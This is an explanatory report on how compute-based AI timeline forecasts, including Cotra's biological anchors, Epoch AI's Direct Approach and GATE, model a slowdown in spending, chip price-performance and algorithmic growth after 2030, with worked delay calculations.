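# How quantitative AI timeline models handle a slowdown in compute growth after 2030

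## How a compute-based forecast turns growth rates into a date

An AI timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most well-known models start from computing power, or compute. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI with that ability, projects how much developers will have each year, and finds the year when the projected supply exceeds the requirement. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used a similar idea decades ago, when they both expected large advances once computers passed certain thresholds of raw power. Research on scaling laws, which are fairly simple functions relating an AI system's performance to the compute used to build it, has since given the idea firmer support. For that reason, the research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation, around compute.

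Compute cannot keep growing at its current rate. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and the cost of such runs now rises about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate continued, by 2035 a single run would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. Growth has to slow before then, so every compute-based model includes, explicitly or implicitly, an assumption about what happens after the current trend ends.

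### Compute, effective compute and the requirement

Forecasters measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that figure at 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Experiment compute is the computing power developers use for research trials rather than the final training run, and it matters to forecasts because those trials produce better methods. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of a thousand.

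A count of raw operations misses something, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer of them. This is algorithmic progress. Studies that Epoch AI cites in *GATE* found that the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. Forecasters fold the gain into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year. One FLOP spent with the algorithms of 2025, for instance, might do the work of ten spent with those of 2020. That example comes from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which also gives the identity at the centre of this kind of forecast:

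effective compute = spending on the run × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The middle term is price-performance. Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year, or about 10¹⁸ per dollar. A billion dollars' worth of H100s running at full capacity for a year would deliver about 10²⁷ FLOP. In practice a billion dollars buys less, because chips sit idle part of the time and some of the money goes to buildings, cooling and networking. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient since the base year, a training run using 10²⁷ FLOP would count as 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

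The identity treats the three terms as interchangeable, which is correct for a single training run. Over time they behave a little differently, because a better algorithm raises the output of every chip a developer already owns, but someone has to buy a better chip before it helps.

The forecaster compares this supply with a compute requirement, the amount of effective compute that the model assumes is enough to reach a given milestone. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report and Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach both forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's report treats the human brain as a proof of concept and, in Epoch AI's summary, considers six hypotheses about how much computation went into "training" it. The Direct Approach uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute a language model would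 need before human judges had great difficulty telling its scientific writing from an expert's. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model forecasts AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks, with a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

Two later models use a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the horizon itself. The AI Futures Model uses it to forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. An AC is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

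In the Direct Approach, transformative AI (TAI) becomes achievable in the first year in which algorithmic gains × investment × FLOP per dollar exceeds the compute requirement. Nobody knows any of these quantities precisely, so Epoch AI drew each one from a range, ran the calculation many times, and took the share of runs that had passed the requirement by a given year as the probability of TAI by that year.

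### Why growth rates add

When quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, which is the reason for working in OOM a year:

growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of price-performance + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Growth of 5x a year is about 0.7 OOM a year, because the base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.70. The current rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026.

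| Quantity | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | 0.54 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 0.40 |

In the first three rows, spending and price-performance growth sum to 0.71 OOM a year, almost exactly the measured growth of training compute, even though the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the training figure in 2020. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI uses 3x a year (0.48 OOM), with a range from 2x to 6x. This brings the growth of effective compute to about 1.18 OOM a year, or roughly 15x, with spending contributing nearly half of the OOMs.

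Extrapolating compute this way is fairly reliable over a few years. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Extrapolating from there at 4x to 5x a year, Epoch AI got 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls within that range. But this tested the method only during a period of steady growth, not after the growth rate changes.

### Training compute is outrunning the supply of chips

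The last row of the table raises a difficulty, because training compute grows 5x a year while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5x. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 has compute capacity growing 2.6x in a year, so the lower figure does not appear to be a quirk of quarterly sales. The largest training runs therefore double each year relative to the chip supply, a gain of 0.30 OOM. They can do this by running for longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits.

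Epoch AI attributed 1.53x a year of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, 1.69x to using more chips and 1.41x to faster chips. A separate estimate for language models since 2020 puts growth in training time at 1.4x a year. That is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, about half of the gap between training compute and chip sales. Training time cannot keep growing for much longer, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms, and beyond a certain run length, starting later gives a better result. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

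The share of chips used for a single training run has more room to grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way. Once training time stops growing, that share would have to double every year to keep training compute growing 5x a year, and it would reach 100% in a little over five years. The practical limit must come sooner, because customers, experiments and rival companies also need chips.

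Estimates of how much sooner differ, even within Epoch AI. In 2025 it argued that companies could sustain 5x growth for another one or two years by shifting more of their own compute into training, after which growth would have to slow. Its November 2026 dashboard still shows 5x growth, and Epoch writes there that it expects current trends to continue through 2030. This is one reason to place the slowdown in 2030 in a worked example, though it could come earlier.

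Growth in the training compute of frontier models has slowed before. It averaged 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, but was closer to 4.2x after about 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, one temporary source of growth has already run out, and compute continued to grow at a slower rate.

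In a slowdown, growth continues at a lower rate, while in a plateau the quantity stops growing or grows only as fast as the economy. A simplified version of Davidson's model, which leaves out the effects of AI automation, includes a slowdown. Effective compute first grows about 0.7 OOM a year, then about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a rising share of the world's chips. Both rates are well below today's 1.18, partly because Davidson assumed slower algorithmic progress. After the slowdown, the pace depends on the chip supply, which is itself limited by factories, electricity and construction time.

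### From a slower rate to a later date

The calculation that follows is distance divided by speed. Suppose that at the moment of the break, effective compute is still R OOM short of the requirement. Had the old growth rate, g1, continued, the remaining wait would have been R/g1 years. At the new rate, g2, it is R/g2 years. Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

delay = R/g2 − R/g1

If growth in training compute slows at the start of 2030, and the milestone requires 1,000 times the effective compute reached by then, the remaining gap R is 3 orders of magnitude (OOM). Before the slowdown, training compute grows 5x a year (0.70 OOM) and algorithms improve 3x a year (0.48 OOM), so the combined growth rate g1 is 1.18 OOM a year. Afterwards, training compute grows only 1.5x a year (0.18 OOM) while algorithms still improve 3x a year, so the combined rate g2 is 0.65. The slowdown therefore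 increases the wait from about 2.5 years (R/g1) to about 4.5 (R/g2), moving the milestone from mid-2032 to mid-2034.

The delay in this example is only two years because algorithmic progress is assumed to continue at the same rate. The growth rate of training compute falls by three-quarters, but that of effective compute falls by less than half. This assumption is contestable. Whitfill and colleagues tie algorithmic progress to the growth of experiment compute, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, and the delay is much longer.

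The delay also grows in direct proportion to R. With the same two growth rates, a requirement 1 OOM past the break is met about eight months late, and one 6 OOM past it about four years late. Because g2 is in the denominator, a given cut in g2 adds more delay when growth is already slow. With R = 3, going from 1.18 to 0.98 OOM a year adds half a year, while going from 0.65 to 0.45 adds two years. Forecasters who agree that growth will be slow can therefore still predict very different dates if they disagree about the exact rate.

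A slowdown does not delay a milestone if effective compute meets its requirement before the break. For example, if a milestone requires effective compute 2 OOM above the level at the start of 2027, developers growing it at 1.18 OOM a year get there in about 1.7 years, late in 2028, so a change in growth in 2030 does not affect the date. The delay formula applies only where R is greater than zero; otherwise the delay is zero.

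If a forecast spreads its probability over many possible compute requirements, a slowdown in 2030 leaves the distribution before 2030 unchanged and spreads the rest over more years. The Direct Approach results have this shape. Epoch AI gave a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, so the last fifty years add only six percentage points. The model caps spending and algorithmic gains, and simulations that draw a very high requirement can reach those caps before they meet it. Epoch AI cautioned that such extrapolations can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

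Among milestones that fall after the slowdown begins, later ones are delayed more. In the scenario that Whitfill and colleagues built from OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives four years later than it would if the earlier trend continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone was further away when the slowdown began, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate.

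### Where the later growth rate comes from

In the delay formula, g2 is a number that the forecaster chooses. Some models likewise treat compute growth as exogenous, meaning that the forecaster supplies a fixed curve and nothing in the model can change it. In other models compute growth is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it, for example by having investors spend more on chips as AI becomes more profitable. A slowdown in these models may be temporary, because capable AI can raise investment and push g2 back up. The label in the table refers only to compute, and a model with a fixed compute curve may still calculate algorithmic progress endogenously.

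| Model | Compute growth |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Exogenous |
| Direct Approach | Exogenous |
| Full Takeoff Model | Endogenous |
| *GATE* | Endogenous |
| AI Futures Model | Exogenous |
| Time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues | Exogenous |

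## Spending: growth until a ceiling

Of the three terms that make up effective compute, spending has the most obvious limit, because a developer cannot spend more on a training run than it can earn, borrow or persuade a government to provide. *AI and Compute*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, extrapolated an earlier and faster compute trend without this limit. It found that by June 2026 a single leading model would cost more than the entire output of the United States. Assuming that compute per dollar doubles every two years moved the date only to May 2027. June 2026 has now passed, and the largest runs probably cost a few billion dollars.

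Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and Epoch AI's Direct Approach both avoid this result by assuming that spending grows quickly until it nears a fixed share of economic output, then grows only as fast as the economy.

### Cotra's curve

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) builds its spending curve from an estimate for 2025, an estimate for 2040 and a ceiling. All three refer to spending on compute for one final training run, in 2020 dollars.

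The 2025 figure is $1 billion. When Cotra wrote, she guessed that the most expensive unpublished runs had cost between $2 million and $8 million, so reaching $1 billion meant doubling the cost about every six months, which she thought matched the recent pace. She also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced little more than promising research.

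For 2040, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it believed a training run would produce transformative AI. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and she thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, or $100 billion to $500 billion. The project would also have to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments, so she estimated its total cost at 2 to 10 times that of the final run. She settled on $100 billion for the run.

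Secondary accounts disagree about the growth rate this implies. Cotra's text gives a doubling time of about two years, and Epoch AI repeats that figure in its summary of the report. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the two-year figure too, but lists 2.5 years as the model's input and adds that Cotra, on reviewing the comparison, accepted it as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. The arithmetic falls between them. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. A strict two-year doubling would give $181 billion in 2040, and a 2.5-year doubling $64 billion. (The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison expected far slower growth, with a doubling time of 8.4 years.)

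The ceiling is 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which Cotra assumed would grow 3% a year, roughly the American average over recent decades. She based the 1% on the cost of government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, or roughly 0.3% a year, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, or roughly 0.9% a year. Cotra expected transformative AI to be worth more than either, so she allowed 1% a year for five years, a total of 5% of one year's GDP. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that run can cost 1% of one year's GDP.

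She also considered using a share of world output, but kept to national GDP because it offered more precedents and because she expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation.

Between 2025 and the ceiling, growth slows gradually. Cotra's projections generally follow a logistic curve, the familiar S-shape, drawn on a logarithmic scale. One curve of this kind, which starts at its steepest point in 2025, is

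S(t) = $1 billion × 1.03ᵗ × 10ˣ⁽ᵗ⁾, with x(t) = X · tanh(g·t / X)

Here t is years since 2025, X is the distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude (about 2.5, if 1% of US output is $300 billion), and g is the starting growth rate in excess of GDP growth. The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then flattens out toward 1. Spending outgrows the economy by g × (1 − (x/X)²), so when spending is halfway to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, this excess growth has fallen by a quarter.

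If spending initially doubles every two years, g is 0.14 OOM a year. Spending then reaches about $76 billion in 2040, less than half of what it would be if it had kept doubling at that rate, and does not reach half the ceiling until about 2049. Most of the slowdown therefore happens well before spending reaches the ceiling.

### The Direct Approach's curve

Epoch AI's 2023 model uses the same inputs but draws most of them from ranges. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and caps spending at a share of world output, which it puts at $117 trillion. The median share is 0.14%, about $165 billion, and the 80% interval runs from 0.0137% to 1.46%, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Cotra's 1% of American output, about $300 billion, is nearly twice Epoch AI's median and well inside the 80% interval.

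If S is what spending would be without a limit and L is the cap, investment in a given year is

I = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

The formula has almost no effect while S is far below the cap, L. When S is a tenth of L, investment is still 95% of S. Investment reaches 63% of L when S equals L, and 95% of L when S is three times L. If S grows 3.5x a year, it goes from a tenth of L to three times L in under three years. Spending in this model therefore grows at close to its full rate until shortly before the cap and then flattens abruptly, whereas Cotra's curve bends over decades.

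Epoch AI first set spending growth at 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend among the very largest runs. In October 2023 it decided that the trend among all significant runs was a better guide and raised the range to between 146% and 246% a year, or about 2.5x to 3.5x. The technical specification attached to the model still lists the older rate, so anyone who rebuilds the model from that specification will get a much later ceiling, as the table below shows.

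Users of the original web page could replace Epoch AI's default ranges for investment, hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement with their own. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024 but left the code available, so changing the spending cap now requires editing the code.

### When the ceiling binds

Because both curves approach the ceiling smoothly, neither has an exact date on which it binds. A convenient substitute is the date when spending would cross the ceiling if nothing slowed it down. The ceiling itself rises with the economy, so the wait is

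years = ln(ceiling / starting cost) ÷ (ln of spending growth − ln of output growth)

where both growth figures are yearly multiples. The table uses output growth of 3% a year for the United States and 2.6% for the world.

| Starting cost | Growth in spending | Ceiling | Years to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2025 | 3.5x a year | 1% of US output | 4.7 | late 2029 |
| $1 billion in 2025 | doubling every 2 years | 1% of US output | 18 | 2043 |
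| $1 billion in 2025 | doubling every 2.5 years | 1% of US output | 23 | 2048 |
| $61 million in 2023 | 3x a year (Direct Approach, revised) | 0.0137% of world output | 5.3 | 2028 |
| $61 million in 2023 | 3x a year (Direct Approach, revised) | 0.14% of world output | 7.5 | 2030 |
| $61 million in 2023 | 3x a year (Direct Approach, revised) | 1.46% of world output | 9.7 | late 2032 |
| $61 million in 2023 | 1.6x a year (Direct Approach, original) | 0.14% of world output | 17 | 2040 |

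When spending reaches its ceiling depends far more on the growth rate than on the height of the ceiling. If spending grows 3.5x a year, a ceiling ten times higher delays that date by less than two years, compared with about seven years under Cotra's two-year doubling. Epoch AI's range for the ceiling spans a factor of a hundred, but at its revised growth rate, spending would reach any ceiling in that range between 2028 and 2032.

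In this comparison, the path that reaches the spending ceiling earlier is the more optimistic one. The 3.5x path reaches it in 2029 and has more compute in every year until Cotra's slower path catches up in the 2040s. On the 3.5x path, a developer could spend nearly $350 billion on a run in 2030. On Cotra's path, where spending doubles every two years, it would spend under $6 billion.

Once spending reaches its ceiling, it grows about 3% a year (0.013 OOM), compared with 0.54 OOM today. In this report's terms, spending plateaus but compute growth only slows down, because chips keep getting cheaper. If price-performance still improves 1.49x a year, training compute grows about 1.5x a year. The worked example in the previous section used the same rate for the years after 2030, so it can be read as the case where spending reaches its ceiling and the other trends continue.

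### What AI cost in 2026

Developers rarely publish what their largest runs cost, so any figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. If the cost of the largest run grew from $61 million in 2023 at Epoch AI's rate of 3.5x a year, it would reach about $750 million in 2025 and $2.6 billion in 2026.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was therefore close, although in 2022, after technology shares fell, she thought it somewhat less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judged that she was also close on spending growth and that her serious error was in algorithmic progress. That verdict seems too generous about the years after 2025, when she assumed spending would double every two years. That is growth of 1.4x (0.15 OOM) a year, while training costs are rising 0.54 OOM a year, more than three times as fast.

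Total spending on AI is much larger than the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. On these figures, the largest run costs about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute budget and about a four-hundredth of the industry's capital spending. Capital spending buys chips and buildings that last for years, and most of them are used to serve customers, run experiments or recommend videos. The cost of a run covers only a few months' use of some of those chips.

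Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP applies to the cost of a single training run. Comparing it with total AI spending would wrongly suggest that AI passed the ceiling some time ago. The largest run of 2026 cost $2.6 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP, so the cost could grow a hundredfold before reaching 1%. Growing 3.5x a year, it would get there around the end of 2029, which agrees with the first row of the table.

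Total spending may hit a limit sooner. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers have most of the world's AI chips, keeping their compute growing 4x a year would require capital spending to more than double annually. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around a quarter of current American GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Spending on a single run could grow faster than total spending for a while by taking a larger share of it. But a $300 billion run would equal nearly a third of all AI capital spending in 2026, and by Cotra's ratio the whole project would cost between $600 billion and $3 trillion.

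### Is 1% the right ceiling?

Cotra's precedents now look low as a guide to what a society will spend on a technology. Apollo took about 0.9% of American GDP a year at its peak. AI investment is more than three times that share, although some of the money goes to data centres in other countries. Private companies supply most of it, expecting a profit. The precedents are a weaker guide to spending on a single training run. No company has yet spent even 0.1% of GDP on one, and to reach 1% a developer would need either a very large share of the industry's money or government backing. Cotra's ceiling is more plausible as an estimate of what a determined actor could spend than as a prediction of what one will choose to spend.

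The ceiling on spending could be higher if companies spend more on AI as it gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, this depends on whether AI is a gross substitute for other goods. If it is, cheaper training leads companies to shift spending towards AI, and the share of GDP that goes to AI compute rises. If AI is a gross complement, that share falls. Recent experience fits the first case, since developers have raised their spending on training runs 3.5-fold annually even as a dollar has bought more computation every year. This evidence is not conclusive, because investors who expect large profits later would fund the same growth whatever the elasticity of substitution.

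Revenue could also raise the ceiling. The Manhattan and Apollo projects earned nothing, so their budgets depended on what taxpayers would accept. A training run that pays for itself doesn't have that limit, and lenders who have been repaid for one run have a reason to finance a bigger one. If AI also makes the economy grow faster than 3% a year, a ceiling fixed at 1% of it will rise faster too. Models that let automation raise investment include this feedback, but Cotra's curve and the Direct Approach do not.

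The argument for a lower ceiling is that investors and lenders may limit spending. AI capital spending already uses most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, so further growth depends increasingly on debt. In its introduction to a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information described capital, rather than compute, as the emerging bottleneck and put the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. All three companies rent out AI chips, which they have to finance first.

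Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, at least for the near term, by examining how one developer's compute was financed. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. The other $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years.

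The interest rates on the chip debt give some idea of how lenders see the risk. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest block of this protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom did not protect, pays 8.5%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Even so, a rate of 8.5% does not suggest that they were alarmed.

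It is unclear how far this evidence extends. Only 13% of the chip debt relies solely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips. For the rest, lenders rely partly on Broadcom. For the data centres, they rely partly on Google, which gave a similar promise about the rent. The full $50 billion is also only a sixth of 1% of American GDP, and it pays for equipment that Anthropic will use for years. Suppliers that can back $30 billion of debt may not be able to back ten times as much. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems by the end of 2028, which would cost nearly $700 billion at the price of the first gigawatt.

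If lenders did become cautious, they would probably slow the growth of spending long before they set its final level, since they release money in stages as the equipment arrives. If spending per training run started at $2.6 billion in 2026 and grew 2x a year instead of 3.5x, it would reach 1% of American output in 2033 rather than at the end of 2029.

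## Hardware price-performance after the current trend

Once spending on the largest training run reaches its ceiling, developers can get more compute mainly by buying better or cheaper chips. Improving price-performance now accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, 0.17 OOM a year out of 0.70. If spending grew only 3% a year and chips kept improving at the same pace, that share would rise to 93%, and a model's assumption about price-performance would almost entirely determine its forecast of growth in physical compute.

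Price-performance can outlast Moore's law or stall before it, though people often ask only whether Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it does not describe speed or price. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the speed of ordinary processors fell behind the transistor trend after 2005. AI developers did better than the trend because they moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

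### Cotra's price curve

Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 32% more computation each year (0.12 orders of magnitude). Price-performance levels off by 2100 after improving by six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 60 years.

The 2.5-year figure is a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018 prices fell more slowly, halving roughly every 3.5 years, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of hardware, so she was reluctant to extrapolate from one slow decade over most of a century. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's A100 chip, new in 2020, improved on its predecessor enough to suggest that prices were halving every 2 to 2.5 years.

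The table shows what her assumptions imply if the curve has the same S-shape as the spending curve in the previous section and all six OOM are still to come as of 2025.

| Year | Gain since 2025 | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.6 OOM | 1.32x |
| 2040 | 1.8 OOM | 1.29x |
| 2050 | 2.8 OOM | 1.24x |
| 2075 | 4.6 OOM | 1.12x |
| 2100 | 5.4 OOM | 1.05x |

The ceiling on price-performance makes almost no difference before the middle of the century. In 2040, a dollar buys about 11% less compute than it would with no ceiling. A forecast for the 2030s depends on the halving time.

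Cotra could itemise only part of the gain. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her list, which multiplies out to a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3. Designing chips for deep learning contributes a factor of 6, about half of it from moving data less and the rest from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The remaining factor of 8 comes from chips getting cheaper once they stop improving much. Manufacturers can spread their research costs over more years of sales, buyers can keep a chip for longer before it is obsolete, and larger production runs lower the cost per chip.

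A 144-fold gain is 2.2 OOM, a little less than the 256-fold that 20 years of steady halving would give. That leaves 3.8 of the six OOM without a named source. For these, Cotra relied on unforeseen improvements and possible new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that the forecast felt most solid until about 2040 and beyond that "substantially more murky and likely incorrect". She had not interviewed any hardware experts, and she thought these numbers were the most likely in her report to be knowably mistaken.

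In 2022 she corrected the starting point in three ways:

- Her reference chip, the V100, was already on its way out in 2020. The A100 gave 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar.
- She had used rental prices, and big companies pay 2 to 3 times less.
- She had assumed that developers use a third of a chip's peak speed. They had since reached about half, a gain of 1.5x.

Together these corrections raise computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5, an increase that would take 6.5 to 9.4 years on her own trend. The corrected figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and Hadshar judged even that to be inaccurate by 2023. Only the first correction is evidence about the trend, because a bulk discount happens once and a developer who already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double that share.

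### How small transistors can get

Making transistors smaller has been the main way of making chips faster, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when that will end. The researchers considered 21 features that might explain the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that two were enough, transistor size and the number of cores (the units that do calculations in parallel).

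Epoch AI then extrapolated transistor size and the number of cores up to a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at between 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and about 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each, until they reach roughly the smallest number that has worked in the past. Across 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second, after which performance stays flat. Epoch AI estimated that this plateau would start between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

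The forecast covers 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose GPU cores, so it is compatible with the H100 already performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The H100 reaches that speed in 16-bit arithmetic on circuits built for multiplying matrices, where AI developers now get most of their computation.

Epoch AI also expressed the limit as price-performance, giving 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this range seems to be FLOP per GPU instead. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 10²² FLOP over the three years that Epoch AI assumes it lasts. At $10,000 per GPU, the range would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

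The model's dates are reasonable estimates of when shrinking transistors will stop being the easy way to make chips faster, but poor estimates of when price-performance will stop growing. The model uses the manufacturer's name for a process, such as "3 nm", as a stand-in for transistor size, but neighbouring transistor gates on a 3 nm chip are about 48 nanometres apart. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank equally in both directions, about 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area, so density would still improve, though very slowly. The model also leaves out three-dimensional chips and any other type of hardware.

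### Energy per operation

Energy sets a different kind of limit. However cheap chips become, someone has to pay for the electricity, so the most computation a joule can deliver also limits what a dollar can buy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that maximum for CMOS, the technology in almost all current chips. They added up the two main uses of energy in a calculation:

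energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues modeled the energy a chip loses when its transistors switch and the energy it needs to charge the wires between them. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a transistor needs 10 to 100 times that minimum to work reliably. The team gave every term a range, from today's values or official projections down to the lowest they thought practical, and sampled from the ranges. They also checked the energy lost to current leaking through idle transistors and found it small enough to ignore.

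The paper's central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 200 times as efficient as an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. The paper doesn't estimate when hardware will reach this limit. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take until about 2044, with the one-standard-deviation range running from the late 2030s to 2050.

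Electricity is a small expense for now. Running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at American industrial prices, a tenth of the price of the chip. But the energy-efficiency limit conflicts with Cotra's ceiling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, which at the central estimate would power about 10²² FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic. A dollar could buy no more than that even if chips were free. This limit is 3.4 OOM above Cotra's corrected figure for 2025, and her curve would pass it in the late 2050s. Switching entirely to 4-bit arithmetic would raise the limit to 4.6 OOM above that figure and postpone the conflict to the 2070s. Reaching all six OOM would take much cheaper electricity or a technology outside the scope of the estimate, such as reversible computing, which avoids losing most of the energy as heat.

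### Memory and packaging

The energy estimate is optimistic because it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, and a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules and reading a single bit from external memory uses about 5,000, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as some 500 operations. Chip designers get around this by reusing each number many times after fetching it, but faster arithmetic helps little if memory can't supply data fast enough.

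Measures of price-performance mostly use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, but training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of that speed, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Very large runs may do worse. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that in a three-month run of more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. If training compute grows 5x a year from GPT-4, the largest run will reach that size around the middle of 2027. The estimate assumes present technology, and longer runs or faster connections between chips would raise the limit. Epoch AI also calculated that, on current equipment, the steps a model must perform one after another would cap runs somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

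Packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, affects price more directly. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. When these are scarce, better transistors do not make the finished product much cheaper.

### A cap that depends on research spending

Cotra's curve improves on schedule whatever chip companies spend on research. In *GATE*, research spending determines the rate:

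growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

H is price-performance, which GATE calls hardware efficiency, and I is spending on hardware research. The constant θ sets how productive research is, and λ sets how strongly the growth rate responds to extra spending. When φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the last. GATE then adds the cap, which represents physical and engineering limits that slow gains as H nears a theoretical maximum. Users can change this maximum. A separate constraint limits total usable compute because of the heat that computers give off.

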